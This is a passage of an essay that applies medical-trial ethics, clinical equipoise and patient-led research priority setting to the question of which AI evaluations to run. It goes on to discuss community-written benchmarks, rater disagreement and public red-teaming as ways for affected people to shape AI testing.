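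London replies that this arrangement fails when disagreement is severe. If each camp considers the other's treatment irresponsible, no doctor can enrol anyone. Patients then keep getting whichever treatment their doctor favours, and nobody finds out which is better.

Miller and Brody seem right that the value of a question is separate from the duty to a patient. But their proposal is awkward in a hospital, where seriously ill people come to a doctor expecting the best treatment. Joffe and Truog doubt that these people can realistically stop being patients when they enter a trial.

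Fries and Krishnan attack equipoise from another direction. They think companies can usually predict that their drugs will win, as the uniformly favourable rheumatology results suggested, so requiring uncertainty is a pretence. They would replace it with "positive expected value", meaning that a trial must offer participants better prospects on average than they would have outside it. Suppose a new drug should reduce arthritis pain by 40% and usual care reduces it by 20%. A participant with an equal chance of receiving either can expect:

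(40% + 20%) / 2 = 30%

This is better than the 20% from usual care, so the trial is acceptable even though nobody doubts which treatment is better. But if usual care reduced pain by 30% and the trial replaced it with either the new drug or a placebo that reduced pain by 10%, the average would be 25% and the trial would fail the test. Fries and Krishnan would still let a well-informed patient join, perhaps to help others or for a chance of getting the new drug.

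Felson and Glantz (2004), in *A surplus of positive trials*, reply that nobody has such precise figures before a trial, and that sponsors and investigators have a stake in the answer. They add that a patient's consent does not settle what researchers may ethically ask of patients.

Ashcroft objects that a doctor knowingly does less than the best for a patient by offering an average of 30% when a treatment worth 40% exists. This objection is weaker if the new drug is unavailable outside the trial. Ashcroft's more important objection is that the percentages measure only pain. A patient with arthritis of the knee may care more about being able to walk, and a doctor may want to know whether the drug works better than surgery. The sponsor can be nearly certain of the answer to the question it has chosen while patients and doctors remain uncertain about theirs. Ashcroft concedes that some ethical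 trials lack equipoise and that some trials with it are unethical, but would keep equipoise as the usual justification for random assignment.

*Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) divides equipoise into two requirements, concern for welfare and social value. Concern for welfare means that researchers may not give participants a treatment that everyone agrees is inferior. Social value means that the trial should produce information likely to improve care.

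A trial can meet the welfare requirement and still waste money. If clear evidence has already convinced experts that two treatments are equally good, participants lose nothing by being in either group, but the result will hardly help anyone. London and colleagues think the best time for a large trial of a new treatment is when a small group of experts strongly favours it and most of the others still prefer the old one. If researchers wait too long, doctors can become harder to persuade. In 1970, a well-run trial found that the diabetes drug tolbutamide was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors who already believed in it were not convinced.

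Researchers still disagree about how evenly opinion must be divided, especially in trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* accepts equipoise for conventional trials but doubts that it works as well for designs that change as results come in. In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) answer a critic who had called such unequal assignment unethical. They write that equipoise "does not require an equal distribution of anything". They argue that if 40% of experts may ethically prescribe a treatment to all their patients, it cannot be unethical for a trial to give a patient some chance of receiving it.

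### What applies to AI evaluations

Published work has applied equipoise to medical AI. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) considers whether AI chooses embryos better than existing methods do. It finds that equipoise is hard to establish, partly because nobody yet knows whether a person working with the AI does better than either alone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) considers withholding a model's risk scores from some patients so that its developers can update it properly. Once doctors know that the scores improve care, there is no equipoise between receiving them and going without.

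In both cases, patients receive one kind of care or another, which is not true of most dangerous capability evaluations. London's version of equipoise extends to research by economists, psychologists and public health workers, but its purpose is still to protect the people in a study. None of these writers proposes using equipoise to decide which AI dangers deserve a test, so that use is an extrapolation from this literature. It works only if we separate social value from the welfare of participants, as London and colleagues do.

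The social value requirement applies well to dangerous capability evaluations. A test should address an uncertainty held by the people who must act on the answer, and it should be able to resolve that uncertainty. In Freedman's terms, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial began with a real disagreement but was too imprecise to settle it. Both those who were worried beforehand and those who were not could reasonably have kept their views.

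Developers are not the only people who have to act. OpenAI has to decide whether to release a model, and a school has to decide what to do about fake nudes of its pupils. A developer may be confident that its image generator refuses obvious requests. Testing those requests again would not help the school, which needs to know whether a determined 14-year-old could get a convincing picture in an evening. This parallels Ashcroft's point about sponsors.

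Freedman's reliance on experts is riskier in AI than in medicine. Refusing a trial of Laetrile makes sense when no competent doctor believes in it. But AI developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models best. If those people agreed that emotional dependence was a minor problem, a rule that required expert disagreement would block a test of it, and users' families would have no way to reopen the question. Karlawish and Lantos's version would give them one. The families' worry alone should not justify a test, however, because someone still has to check that existing evidence has not already answered the question.

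Equipoise also gives a reason to stop testing. Freedman would end a trial once the evidence was strong enough to convince any open-minded clinician. Without such a rule, a developer that already had strong evidence of a danger could commission one study after another and describe the delay as caution.

The duty to participants mostly does not apply. AISI assigned nobody to anything in its Zero Energy test. Uplift studies do assign people, but a healthy volunteer who has to work without AI for eight weeks loses no treatment. London would let researchers ask volunteers to give up some personal interests, such as avoiding boredom. For risks to basic interests, such as health and the freedom to plan one's life, London suggests limits similar to those for paramedics or volunteer firefighters.

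There are exceptions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials that measure wellbeing as well as performance. If researchers randomly assigned lonely or suicidal people to use a chatbot every day, some could come to serious harm, and the researchers would face much the same problem as Fried's doctor.

Evaluations can also hurt people who are not in any study. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) mentions fatal crashes during tests of self-driving systems on public roads, and workers who have to look at disturbing outputs to label them. The Hugging Face breach is another example. Equipoise offers these people little protection because nobody is choosing between two treatments for them, so they need safer test methods.

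### Why a test can be worth running at long odds

Baas and colleagues are right that equipoise doesn't require even odds, but it does require a reasonable minority of experts to favour each treatment. Patients also seem to object when the odds are too uneven. Fries and Krishnan cite a survey in which half the respondents thought a trial unethical if the odds in favour of one treatment went beyond 70:30, and 97% thought so beyond 80:20.

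A test for a dangerous capability doesn't need anything close to this balance. Every expert may think that a harm will probably never happen, and the test can still be worth its cost. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a harm that would cost 1,000 units, and a test would avert it 80% of the time. The expected loss is:

- without the test, 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units
- with the test, 0.02 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 4 units

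The test saves 16 units on average, so it is worth up to 16 units. At even odds, it would be worth up to 400. Uncertainty therefore still matters, but so does the size of the harm, because a 50% chance of losing 40 units would also justify spending 16.

The 80% covers both finding the danger and acting on it. If the developer ignored half the warnings, the test would be worth only 8 units, and if it ignored them all, nothing, however accurate the test was. So the test has to matter to someone who will act on the result.

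The figure of 16 also assumes that nobody would take precautions without the test, and that the precautions cost very little. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units and prevents the harm 80% of the time. A developer would do better to install it immediately than to do nothing, since it saves 16 units on average. A perfect test would then be useful mainly because it would let the developer skip the safeguard in 98% of cases, so it would be worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 units. When a safeguard is cheap, installing it may make more sense than paying for an elaborate evaluation.

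This is standard reasoning about the value of information, applied to invented numbers. Gupta and colleagues have published a related framework for choosing among evaluations. They would choose the evaluation with the highest value of:

expected information gain − weighted ethical harms − expected cost

The ethical harms in their formula include those the evaluation itself causes, such as distress to the people who label outputs. They offer the formula to make evaluators think about the trade-offs and do not put numbers into it. They also don't use it to rank dangerous capabilities, so that use and the 2% example both go beyond what they propose.

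Under this calculation, rare catastrophes don't automatically take priority. A 90% chance of a harm of 30 units would justify spending up to 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 = 21.6 units on an equally effective test, compared with 16 units for the 2% harm. For rare harms, the result also depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If the true chance is 0.2% instead of 2%, the limit falls from 16 units to 1.6. Someone can justify almost any test by imagining a terrible enough outcome and making up a small probability for it.

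The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the developer would bear only 100 of the 1,000 units, the test is worth at most 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 units to the developer. A test that cost 5 units would then be worth running for everyone together but not for the developer alone. The developer could conclude this even if it estimated the risk honestly and didn't want to hide anything.

The people who would bear the other 900 units may also dispute the total of 1,000. An engineer can estimate how often a test would detect a fake nude, but a girl whose classmates have passed one around knows more about how much it hurt her. Fries and Krishnan quote the medical researcher Lilford, who similarly wrote that experts might know the probabilities but "only the patient can know" how much the outcomes matter.

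## How patients gained a say in which treatments are tested

Patients may know best how much an outcome matters to them, but researchers and funders have usually decided which treatments to test without asking them. In 2000, three researchers in Bristol compared the treatments being tested with what the users of research wanted. The gap they found helped persuade British doctors and patients to set up a formal way of choosing research questions together.

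### What patients wanted and what researchers studied

Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, looked at research on osteoarthritis of the knee and found that 550 studies (59%) concerned drugs and 238 (26%) concerned surgery. They then asked "research consumers", including patients and clinicians, what they wanted researchers to study. Of the 67 who answered, 24 put knee replacement first and 14 put education and advice first. Their letter the same year, *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, added that only 3.5% of about 930 studies concerned physiotherapy, although 63% of the patients who answered a question about it had tried it.

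The survey was tiny, and its most popular choice was an operation, although a quarter of the existing studies already concerned surgery. It also compared past research with what patients wanted studied next. After 550 drug studies, a patient can reasonably want the next study to be about something else, even if all 550 were worth doing.

Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) dealt with part of this problem in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* by comparing priorities with trials from roughly the same years. The priorities came from 14 partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians that the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, supported between 2007 and 2013. The trials were random samples of those recruiting in the UK and registered between 2003 and 2012. The table uses the corrected figures from the paper's erratum.

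| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 23 (18%) | 397 (37%) | 689 (86%) |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 29 (23%) | 332 (31%) | 89 (11%) |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet, services and other | 74 (59%) | 340 (32%) | 20 (3%) |
| All treatments mentioned | 126 | 1,069 | 798 |

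Drug companies mostly test drugs, as one would expect. But drugs also made up twice as large a share of the non-commercial trials as of the priorities, and most of these researchers had nothing to sell, so profit can't be the whole explanation. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some of the questions patients care about never occur to researchers, and that drug trials are easier to design and interpret. For example, a researcher can give the comparison group a placebo pill, but it is much harder to devise a placebo for an exercise class.

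The study has several limits, some of which Crowe and colleagues point out. Trials could not be expected to reflect priorities that people were still agreeing on at the time. A registry of mostly clinical trials may also miss research on non-drug treatments that uses other methods. The same pattern might not appear for other illnesses, or for questions just below the top of each list. The 59% also includes questions that named no treatment, such as which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and some of those could lead to drug trials. Crowe, Fenton and Chalmers, three of the five authors, had worked for the Alliance or its sister projects and so had an interest in finding a mismatch.

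The partnerships' procedure could also exaggerate the gap. The partnerships remove any question that good research has already answered, and since researchers have studied drugs the most, this could remove more questions about drugs than about other treatments. The effect may be small, at least in poorly researched fields. A partnership on pressure ulcers (bedsores) removed only one question for this reason.

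*Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* (Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020), a broader review, collected 331 top-ranked priorities from 34 exercises in Western countries. Of the 148 that concerned treatment, 25 (17%) were specifically about medication, close to the 18% in the earlier study. However, 17 of the exercises were themselves Alliance partnerships and six more had adapted its method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Another 45 priorities were about which treatment is best or how types of treatment compare, and the answer to some of those could be a drug.

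### From an open survey to a list of ten

The Alliance began work in 2004. By 2024, more than 150 of its priority setting partnerships had published lists of research priorities (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024, *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*). Each partnership usually covers one condition or area of care. It raises its own money, which can't come from companies. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the UK's main funder of health research, pays for the Alliance's central staff.

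A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians first agrees on a plan. The partnership then runs an open survey in which people say, in their own words, what they would like research to find out. An information specialist sorts the answers and merges similar ones, with help from the steering group. A hundred complaints about dressings might become three or four questions about which dressing works best on which kind of wound.

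Next, the partnership checks that each question is unanswered. A question stays on the list if no reliable systematic review from the past three years addresses it, or if such a review shows that the answer is uncertain. Suppose a review estimates that a treatment multiplies the risk of an asthma attack by 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.10. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the question remains open. If a result is statistically significant, someone with clinical knowledge judges whether the effect is large enough to matter.

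This check tests whether there is a gap in the evidence, whereas Freedman's version of equipoise depends on disagreement among experts. Experts can agree even when the evidence is lacking. For example, every nurse on a ward may prefer the same mattress although nobody has tested it properly.

A vote, usually online and open for a month or two, then cuts the list to 30 questions or fewer. Finally, patients, carers and clinicians meet for a workshop. They discuss and rank the shortlisted questions in small mixed groups, then change groups and rank the questions again. The whole meeting then agrees on a top ten. Researchers can't vote, because the Alliance thinks they have a vested interest in the research agenda.

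Combining ranks favours questions that everyone considers fairly important. Suppose three groups rank 21 questions, and the organisers add up the ranks and put the lowest total first. A question that one group ranks first and the other two rank fifteenth scores 1 + 15 + 15 = 31, so it finishes behind a question that all three rank eighth, which scores 24. This method is reasonable for a list of shared priorities, but it can hurt people whose problem is serious and uncommon.

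The asthma partnership was one of the first, and it seems to have drawn up its shortlist without a public vote. The James Lind Alliance's *Research priorities in Asthma* (2007) describes the workshop in London that March, where people with asthma, carers, clinicians and staff from the charity Asthma UK reduced 21 questions to ten. They dropped a question about magnesium sulphate because a trial was already under way. One participant had ranked the long-term effects of steroids low, assuming that doctors already knew them. The group eventually ranked the long-term side effects of asthma drugs first and breathing exercises seventh.

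That seventh place probably depended on how the participants counted questions. Ruth Stewart, a social scientist who observed the meeting, writes in *Reflective report on the James Lind Alliance Asthma Priority Setting Meeting* that they merged five questions about side effects into one, and were pleased that this made room for a wider range of topics. If the five had stayed separate and taken the first five places, and the rest had kept their order, breathing exercises would have come eleventh and missed the list. Some participants remained sceptical about merging, and Stewart reports that the facilitators ended that discussion by pointing to the consensus in the room.

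### The breathing exercise trial

Crowe and colleagues credit the partnership for a trial of breathing exercises that NIHR funded. They quote Stephen Holgate, an asthma specialist who attended the workshop, as saying the subject would never otherwise have won so much enthusiastic support. Holgate and Jenny Versnel, who had attended for Asthma UK, later co-wrote the trial report. A list probably has a better chance of influencing research if some of the people who made it can act on it.

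In *Physiotherapy breathing retraining for asthma* (2018), Bruton, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 655 patients to a DVD and booklet of breathing exercises, three sessions with a physiotherapist, or usual care. The main outcome was quality of life after 12 months, scored from 1 to 7. The DVD group averaged 5.40, the physiotherapy group 5.33 and the usual-care group 5.12. After adjustment, the DVD group scored 0.28 points higher than the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.44). The exercises made no significant difference to lung function.

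A trial that had measured only lung function would therefore have found no benefit. But the improvement was small. Asthma researchers usually treat 0.5 points as the smallest change a patient would notice, and even the upper end of the interval is below that, though some individuals may have gained much more than the average. Patients also knew whether they had received a DVD, which could have affected how they rated their own lives. Only 4% of the people invited took part. *Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma*, a newer review, cites a 2020 synthesis that included this trial and found possible benefits, with certainty ranging from moderate to very low depending on the outcome.

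The patients at the workshop had asked a good question, but the trial that answered it enrolled nobody until more than five years later. The answer was a modest yes. After the trial, the researchers put the exercises online for free. Their account of that effort, *One year later*, says that the National Health Service (NHS) had too few suitably trained physiotherapists to teach everyone in person.

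### Trials that a health service commissions

A funder can also broaden research by choosing a question and inviting researchers to answer it. When NIHR commissions a trial, it publishes a brief that often specifies the patients, treatment, comparator and outcomes, and research teams compete for the work. More traditionally, researchers propose their own questions and the funder picks the best proposals.

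In *Descriptive survey of non-commercial randomised controlled trials in the United Kingdom, 1980-2002*, Chalmers, Rounding and Lock (2003) classified 1,464 trials by funder. The NHS and government health departments had funded 770, the Medical Research Council 323 and charities 371. The health service's trials covered more kinds of treatment and a wider range of illnesses, including trials of education, psychological therapy, social care and the organisation of services, which the other funders rarely supported. The research council and charities concentrated on drug trials and cancer.

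Chalmers and colleagues think this is probably because the health service commissioned research in neglected areas, while the other funders responded to what investigators proposed. That is plausible, but a survey like this can't prove it. The health service funded more than twice as many trials as either of the others, which gave it more chances to cover unusual subjects. Wealthy cancer charities also had good reason to fund cancer research. And commissioning gives the choice to officials and their advisers, who may or may not ask patients.

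Commissioning can also stop suddenly. Of 615 trials that the health service funded between 1991 and 2002, 514 came from programmes that stopped taking on new trials between 1999 and 2002, partly because of a reorganisation.

Commissioned trials may also bring researchers less prestige. *Quality and costs of commissioned vs. researcher-led NIHR research* (Hammond and Hay, 2025) compared 30 commissioned trials with 52 that researchers had proposed. The commissioned trials appeared in journals with an average impact factor of 40.8, compared with 111.2 for the researcher-proposed trials. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Total costs were about the same for both groups.

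Hammond and Hay take this as a sign that researchers' own ideas lead to better research, but journal prestige is a poor measure of whether a trial helped anyone. They acknowledge that commissioned trials may address harder or less fashionable questions. All but one of the 30 published their main results in a journal, so the commissioned work did get done. More worryingly, Hammond and Hay suggest that researchers who want the money may not tell a funder when its question is badly framed. A patient group that wrote such briefs could have the same problem.

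### AIDS activists and the design of trials

American AIDS activists gained influence by being much more confrontational. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS had very few treatments and often could not get experimental drugs outside a trial. Some trials gave half the participants a placebo, barred participants from taking other medicines, or excluded many people with the disease. In October 1988, the group ACT UP protested at the FDA's headquarters.

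Some activists also learned enough immunology and statistics to argue with researchers about trial design. They asked for trials that admitted more women and more people who injected drugs, and that let participants keep taking medicines to prevent deadly infections. They also wanted people who could not join a trial to have access to promising drugs. By the early 1990s, activists had seats on committees of the US government's main network for AIDS trials.

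Researchers had scientific reasons to accept some of these demands. A trial is a better guide to ordinary practice if it admits ordinary patients and lets them keep taking their other drugs. Freedman made the same point in criticizing "fastidious" trials. Patients could also undermine a trial they considered unfair, and some did so by sharing their pills so that everyone got at least some of the real drug.

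The activists' choice of endpoint turned out less well. People with a fatal disease had every right to want drugs quickly, and many activists wanted the FDA to speed up approval by relying on surrogates such as the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In 1993, the Concorde trial, a large European study, reported that people who started the drug AZT early had higher CD4 counts but did not live significantly longer than those who waited. CD4 counts were therefore not a reliable guide to survival, and some activists began to press for larger trials and stronger evidence before approval.

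### How fatigue became an outcome

In rheumatoid arthritis, patients changed what trials measure without a public fight. An international group called OMERACT has promoted core outcome sets since 1992 (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017, *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*). A core outcome set is a short list of outcomes that every trial in a field should report, so that people can compare results. The original set for rheumatoid arthritis included pain, disability, and swollen and tender joints, but not fatigue.

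Patients first took part in an OMERACT conference in 2002, and they told the researchers that fatigue was one of the worst parts of the disease. Rheumatologists had known that their patients were tired but had not thought that drug trials needed to report it. Researchers then looked for questionnaires that measured fatigue reliably, and in 2006 the conference agreed that trials should measure it whenever possible, in addition to the existing set of measures.

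This was a smaller change than choosing which treatments to test, since a company can add a fatigue questionnaire to a trial and still design the rest to suit itself. But it may be easier to spread, because one agreement can affect every later trial in the field. Patients could also help decide how large a benefit has to be to count as important. Heneghan and colleagues cite research in which people with rheumatoid arthritis considered an improvement really important only when it was three to four times as large as the usual minimum.

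Progress elsewhere has been slow. Heneghan and colleagues report that the share of cardiovascular trials that measured quality of life tripled between 1997 and 2010, but only to 16%.

### What happened to the priorities

The published evidence mostly gives examples of Alliance priorities that were later funded or answered, not how many were. Crowe and colleagues say that some partnerships have been much better than others at interesting funders, and that several charities later commissioned research on their lists. Crocker and colleagues mention reported shifts in funding and organisational culture. These reports are encouraging, but partnerships that achieved nothing have less reason to publish their results.

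Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If researchers had taken up 30 of 100 priorities within ten years, the partnerships might have had a large effect or none, depending on how many similar questions researchers took up without a partnership's help.

The pressure ulcer partnership shows how a list of priorities can stall. Madden and Morley (2016), in *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership*, describe a meeting between the partnership's steering group and the NIHR centre that turns priorities into commissioned trials. The centre hoped the group would narrow its broad questions into precise ones, but the group had no money left to do this. It also felt it had no right to reinterpret what hundreds of people had submitted, and thought research teams should narrow the questions with patients. Later attempts to find out what had happened to the priorities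 failed.

A partnership also ranks questions about only one condition. Its members can decide that turning patients in bed should be tested before a new dressing, but not whether bedsores deserve more money than asthma. Funders still make that decision by other means.

Madden and Morley cite a Canadian trial that tested the effect of including patients when communities set priorities for improving the care of chronic illness. Patients and professionals influenced each other and agreed more on common priorities, but including patients made the process longer and more expensive. The trial is useful because it had a comparison group, but it concerned health services, not research questions, and agreement doesn't guarantee better health.

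The US has tried this on a larger scale. Congress created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) in 2010 to fund comparisons between treatments that patients and doctors have to choose between. PCORI expects the teams it funds to work with patients throughout a project. Many teams have described how patients changed which outcomes they measured or how they recruited participants. These accounts make it fairly clear that patients can change a study, but they are much weaker evidence that the changes made the study more useful, because there is usually no version of the same study designed without patients' input to compare it with.

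### Who takes part and whose wording survives

The people most affected by a condition can be the least able to join a partnership. Most people at risk of pressure ulcers are frail, elderly and barely mobile. But of the patients who answered the partnership's second survey, 93% lived at home and 59% were between 40 and 64. Team members visited two care homes to correct this. Most residents were happy to chat but did not want to do the paperwork the ethics rules required. Others had so many illnesses already that a sore they might never get seemed too remote to discuss.

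One remedy is to build a partnership around people whom others have left out. Asthma + Lung UK's *Equal Breath PSP* describes a partnership on lung health among people of Black heritage in the UK. The partnership's plan, *Protocol for a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, says that doctors have often missed, misdiagnosed or inadequately treated respiratory conditions in Black patients. In a general partnership on lung disease, a problem specific to this group could easily rank below one that everyone considers fairly important.

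Critics also worry about tokenism, or inviting patients without giving them real influence. Stewart noticed that the few clinicians at the asthma workshop tended to dominate the discussion, sometimes by using technical language or mentioning their qualifications. But everyone listened carefully when patients described living with asthma. Ten of the 11 people who later answered a question about their influence felt that their views had shaped the final list. The pressure ulcer workshop was less comfortable, and some patients and carers felt that particular professionals were not hearing them.

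Patients can also lose influence before anyone meets, when organisers turn their stories into research questions. A woman wrote to the pressure ulcer partnership about her husband, who was paralysed by multiple sclerosis and had lived with two sores for more than eight years. The project's lead replied with six possible questions, about particular dressings, posture, mattresses, pain control and where on the body a sore is. She was interested in these, but she most wanted to know how to make the sore heal.

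A trial has to compare something specific, so somebody had to reword her question. The new wording left out part of what she was asking, because a trial can successfully compare two dressings without healing her husband's wound. Madden and Morley mention another partnership that accepted only questions suitable for randomised trials. It rejected a disproportionate number of the questions from patients and carers, many of whom were hoping for a cure.

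The pressure ulcer partnership also received many questions that were not about treatment, such as what causes sores and how they are likely to develop. It put 220 of them on its website and asked anyone who used them to get in touch, but by 2016 nobody had. The Alliance has since let partnerships decide whether to include questions that go beyond treatment. Crocker and colleagues analysed 515 priorities from 2016 to 2020 and found that the main themes included causes and prevention, diagnosis, families and carers, and how services work.

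## Ways for affected groups to set AI evaluation questions

AI evaluation has no established counterpart to the James Lind Alliance, but several projects have asked people outside the industry to help test models. These projects gave participants very different amounts of influence. In order from least to most, a participant might:

- rate a model's answers to questions that someone else chose;
- attack a model, trying to make it produce a kind of harm the organisers have named;
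- propose harms for evaluators to test;
- decide which tests evaluators run, or what result is acceptable.

A man who lost his savings to a caller using a copy of his daughter's voice could, as a rater, say how convincing he found a scam script or, as an attacker, try to make a model write one. But if the organisers had not thought of scams, he could raise the subject only if he were allowed to propose harms. To make sure that anyone tested for scams, he would need a share in the decision about what to test.

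### Raters who disagree

In their review of safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues recommend involving affected communities, partly because demographic groups have rated the same harms differently. Their evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the review. In that study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated answers that a small model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

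Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a statistical model for ranked scores, so they are probably differences in odds. If so, where half of women scored an answer above a given toxicity level, about 45% of comparable men would, which is a modest gap. Neither ethnicity nor politics made a significant difference to the toxicity ratings.

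Benchmark designers often turn such ratings into a single label by majority vote, which can hide even a very large gap. Suppose 50 women and 50 men rate an answer, and 70% of the women but only 20% of the men consider it harmful. The number of votes for "harmful" is

50 × 0.70 + 50 × 0.20 = 45

The majority label is "harmless", and anyone who later uses the benchmark can't see that most of the women disagreed. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women did not prevent this. A small group has even less chance of changing the label. If five of 100 raters have been stalked and all five recognise that an answer would help a stalker, they still need 46 of the other 95 to agree to reach a majority.

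Publishing the ratings by group would fix the labelling problem, but a demographic group does not have a single opinion. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group and found scores between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Members of a group also differ in their exposure to a harm. For example, a woman whose former partner has circulated fake nudes of her knows things that most women in an online survey don't.

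Disagreement of this kind matters most when evaluators have to judge how bad an outcome is, and much less when they are asking a factual question that a vote can't settle, such as whether a model can break into a network.

### Public attacks and community-written tests

Organisers of public red-teaming exercises invite people to attack a model and report what goes wrong. The best-known exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference, with models from leading developers. A smaller event in February 2024, in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined attacks with discussion of how AI might be used in important areas of Black life. Such exercises can reveal unexpected failures, but the organisers choose the targets and decide what counts as a success.

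*Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Stanford HAI's account of a workshop, reports that OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said attacks by the company's external red-teaming network lead to new evaluations. OpenAI had recruited these testers, though, and the account doesn't name any evaluation that resulted. At the same workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual arrangement in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

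Some projects go further and have communities write the tests. In October 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI and turns them into evaluations, described a test of free expression built with input from 2,200 people in the US, the UK and India. Its most detailed published work is Samiksha, an Indian programme it runs with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few other opportunities.

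In the first Samiksha study, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five health organisations about what people ask chatbots and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The questions included whether papaya leaves help with dengue, whether wearing jeans at night makes women infertile, and whom to believe when the older women of the family and the hospital disagree about breastfeeding. People have to make decisions about these matters, but few of them would appear in a medical exam.

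The organisers still influenced the questions. When they gave a snakebite as an example, workers wrote several questions about rat bites. The workers were aged 19 to 36 and already used chatbots regularly, so the study reached few of the people who would find a chatbot hardest to use.

Twenty-three workers, including 12 of the question writers, rated answers from three models. Hamna and colleagues also had two AI models rate the answers, to see whether AI could replace human raters. The AI raters' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the workers' scores. The workers marked answers down for missing information and subtle errors that the AI raters tended to overlook.

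The workers were not necessarily right when they disagreed with the AI raters. They said they found accuracy hard to judge, although they were confident about clarity and relevance. The common objection that lay people lack technical knowledge is correct about judging accuracy, and Hamna and colleagues recommend that experts apply a separate set of criteria to accuracy and safety. That objection applies to marking answers, but the workers had no comparable difficulty coming up with realistic questions once they had some training.

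Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. Domain experts now check a sample of the community's ratings.

### Whether developers changed their tests

There is little evidence that any of this has changed developers' tests. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes a process in which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria. The paper also describes a mental health evaluation covering suicide, child safety and psychotic symptoms. The organisation says that its evaluations influenced how companies tuned their models and planned releases in 2025, and that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used its public dialogues to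 help set their evaluation agendas. But it doesn't name any test that these companies or institutes added or dropped.

Anthropic is a partner in evaluations of legal and farming advice in India, which is firmer evidence of interest. Bad advice about pests or court procedure can ruin a family, but it is not among the dangers Anthropic has promised to assess before release.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a paper on public involvement in AI governance, suggests that public input has so little effect partly because organisers often record what participants found in a written report, not in a test that someone can run again on the next model. The Collective Intelligence Project does write reusable tests, but they change nothing unless a developer or regulator runs them and takes notice of the results.

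In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 exercise, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, members of the public considered which AI risks mattered most, and OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience". Citizens Foundation (2023) reports that participants were especially worried about people relying too much on systems they do not fully understand. The recommendations included building evaluations for overreliance. OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, discussed the results with six participants and said it had considered the findings.

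OpenAI added its test for emotional reliance, one form of overreliance, only in October 2025. Members of the public had pointed to a closely related problem more than two years earlier, so they could propose a useful evaluation question but had no way to get it adopted.

Deliberative panels, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views, have not had the power to set evaluation questions. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an online process in which members of the public helped draft principles for training a model. This gave them some influence over how the model behaved, but not over what the company tested. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on generative AI with Meta. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the forum as a way for people to learn about AI and reflect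 on it together.

The largest recent panels are the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries in 2025. In one finding, 13.7% said that someone they knew had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI. This doesn't mean that 13.7% of people have had one. If each participant would hear about such an experience from any of 100 acquaintances, the rate *q* that would produce the result is given by

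1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.137

so *q* is about 0.15%. The calculation is rough, because nobody knows how many acquaintances people had in mind and one striking case may be known to many of them. But asking about acquaintances is a sensible way to look for a harm that few people in an ordinary survey would have experienced themselves.

### Reasons to give exposed people a say

One reason to let affected groups set evaluation questions is that they bear the risk. Stanford FSI gives the democratic argument that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. This argument is particularly strong for people who never use the product. A patient can refuse to join a trial, but developers don't ask pensioners for permission before releasing a model that could help someone defraud them.

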